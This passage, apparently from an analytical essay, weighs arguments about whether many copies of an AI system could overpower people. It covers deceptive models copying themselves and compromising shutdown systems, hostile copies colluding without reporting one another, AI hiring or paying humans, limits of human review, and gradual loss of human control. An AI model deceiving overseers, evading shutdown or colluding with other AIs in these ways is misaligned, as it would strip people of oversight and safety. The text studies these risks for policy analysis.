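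The reply about hidden bases holds only if nobody notices in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a deceptive model could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down by the time people discovered the deception. The 2026 replication tests support part of this, but the agents in them were told to copy themselves and had weak targets. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that scattered incidents would persuade the world to give up something so profitable.

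Even when people notice, they may be reluctant to act. A developer can stop its copies in minutes if they only write software, but a hospital that relies on them to manage its drugs and records has to consider what will happen to its patients without them. The off switch may not help against a coup, because the plotters may control it.

### Copies on the defenders' side

If some copies became hostile, companies and governments would still have others, which they could use to find weaknesses in software, watch for suspicious behaviour and design defences. For example, if a tenth of 100 million copies turned against people, the other 90 million could help to stop them.

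Karnofsky thinks this balance of power would fail if AI systems generally have different goals from people and are willing to co-operate with one another. He says the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This is correct given his assumption, but his argument depends almost entirely on it. The hostile copies would have to win over copies with different instructions, and models from rival companies, without any of them reporting the plot. If a developer's copies all share one fault, its whole workforce could join the hostile side, so defenders would be safer with several unrelated models.

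Having more defenders than attackers may also not be enough. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect the whole system, although they can test it first and fix the weaknesses they find. Defence is harder in biology because even if copies could design a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions while the disease spread.

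Governments can improve these odds in advance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers a critic who wants to restrict which models companies can release. It recommends making society more resilient to attacks instead, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for this. If they remain reluctant, having many copies won't help defenders much.

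### From thinking to power

The objections so far assume that a large enough group of thinkers would be powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think people can stop AI from turning capability into power.

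Some of the obstacles are physical. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares described AI that copies itself, never eats and builds its own infrastructure. His host, Nate Hagens, replied that it does eat electricity. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, however many copies work on the plans.

Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his first risk, but he doesn't find it convincing. He says AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or design and build robots. He also notes that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. Kokotajlo goes further in his interview with Rodriguez, imagining AI hiring millions of unskilled people and telling each of them by phone which part goes where. Later, robots would build more robots. His upper limit on how fast such an economy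 could grow is the growth rate of grass, which can double in a few weeks with only sun and a little water.

The phone-guided workers are believable, because companies already direct drivers and warehouse staff by app. The comparison with grass is weaker. Grass shows that self-copying machinery can physically double that fast, but it only has to reproduce itself, from materials found nearly everywhere. A robot economy would also need copper mines, chip factories and machines that currently come from a handful of suppliers. These obstacles would probably delay an AI workforce for years. They would matter less if people built the robots and power stations for profit, as Karnofsky expects.

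Other obstacles are legal and organisational. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the number of copies is an inadequate measure of what AI can do, because useful work may also depend on local information, special tools and permission. A million copies that can only read a hospital's records can't change a prescription, though even one might do harm through a doctor who trusts its advice, or through another system with wider access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI no more access than each job needs, along with automatic cut-offs, audits and monitoring.

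They also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people, because people have always become more powerful by using tools. They concede that a person adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they think few important tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

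Even if hostile copies found it harder to recruit allies by persuasion, they could still pay them. AI Frontiers mentions a language model that asked its followers on the social network X for money to rent a server. The model ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, although a person looked after the account and the money.

The comparison with AI-assisted people works well when the assistant is trustworthy. If it isn't, people may be worse off than if they had worked alone, because they will act on bad advice. A large number of copies is also hard to supervise. If 100 million copies each made one important decision a day, and a reviewer needed five minutes to check each decision, reviewing them all would take more than a million people working full-time. With a million copies, it would take about 10,400. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that checking every decision would be impractical,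 and that reviewers would end up approving things automatically. Their alternatives rely on automatic safeguards, which have to work even when the AI is trying to get around them.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's whole position. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment, meaning AI whose own goals are the intended ones. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* is more sympathetic. It grants that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much change AI will bring.

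Both sides may be right about different institutions. A hospital can take years to approve a new system, and a court even longer, so slow adoption protects people fairly well against sudden unemployment. It protects them less from an AI company that puts a million copies to work on its own research, because the company doesn't need a customer's approval. An army that fears a rival may also adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about a company so large that its failure could cause civilisation to collapse, so they want AI to be decentralised.

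### Losing control without a fight

A workforce of copies could also displace people without any attack or coup, even if the copies were neither misaligned nor superhuman. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another because the copies make them faster and more cheaply. If nobody trained the next generation of judges, engineers and officials, people might eventually be unable to take the decisions back.

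Sienicki and Sienicki divide this process into three steps, in which people transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to recover it. The transfer alone is weak evidence of a permanent loss, since a government that keeps trained staff and the legal right to cancel a contract can reverse it. The last step is the hardest to establish. People have rebuilt institutions after wars and revolutions, but they usually relied on skills that had survived. With AI, those skills could disappear while everything seemed to be going well.

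Karnofsky gives little weight to economic disruption. He regards mass unemployment and unrest as real concerns, but thinks civilisation has survived world wars and huge social changes without coming close to collapse. That is a fair reply to a claim about collapse, but it doesn't address the concern about lost influence, because a society can remain rich and orderly while most of its people have no say in how it is run.

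### Fewer copies or slower sharing

Some of the arguments depend much more than others on the size of the workforce. The table compares 100 million copies with one million. It also includes a case in which a skill one copy learns takes weeks instead of seconds to reach the others, although copies can still send one another ordinary messages instantly.

| Argument | One million copies instead of 100 million | Sharing in weeks instead of seconds |
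|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: defeat by numbers | Much weaker at first, since working-age people outnumber the copies 5,000 to one instead of 50 to one | Slightly weaker; each copy already starts with human-level skills |
| Amodei: a country of geniuses | Economic disruption shrinks a great deal, misuse for destruction hardly at all | Somewhat weaker; the copies adapt more slowly to new jobs and new defences |
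| Yudkowsky and Soares: a superhuman mind | Almost unchanged, though their claim about human-level AI gets much weaker | Almost unchanged |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar: seizure of power | Little changed, since a million is close to the number of Americans on active military duty | Almost unchanged; training supplies both the loyalty and the skills |

A smaller workforce may only postpone the danger. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and the amount each copy needs does not rise, one million copies become 100 million in two years. If the number of copies grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the same increase takes a little under four years. The delay would be valuable if governments used it to secure model weights, track chips and decide who may give orders to the copies.

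Slower sharing would also affect defenders. If hostile copies invented a new way to break into banks, the banks' own copies would need to learn to recognise it, and a delay of weeks could do more harm to the banks than to the attackers. A written warning would reach every bank in seconds but would help only if the defending copies could act on it without further training.
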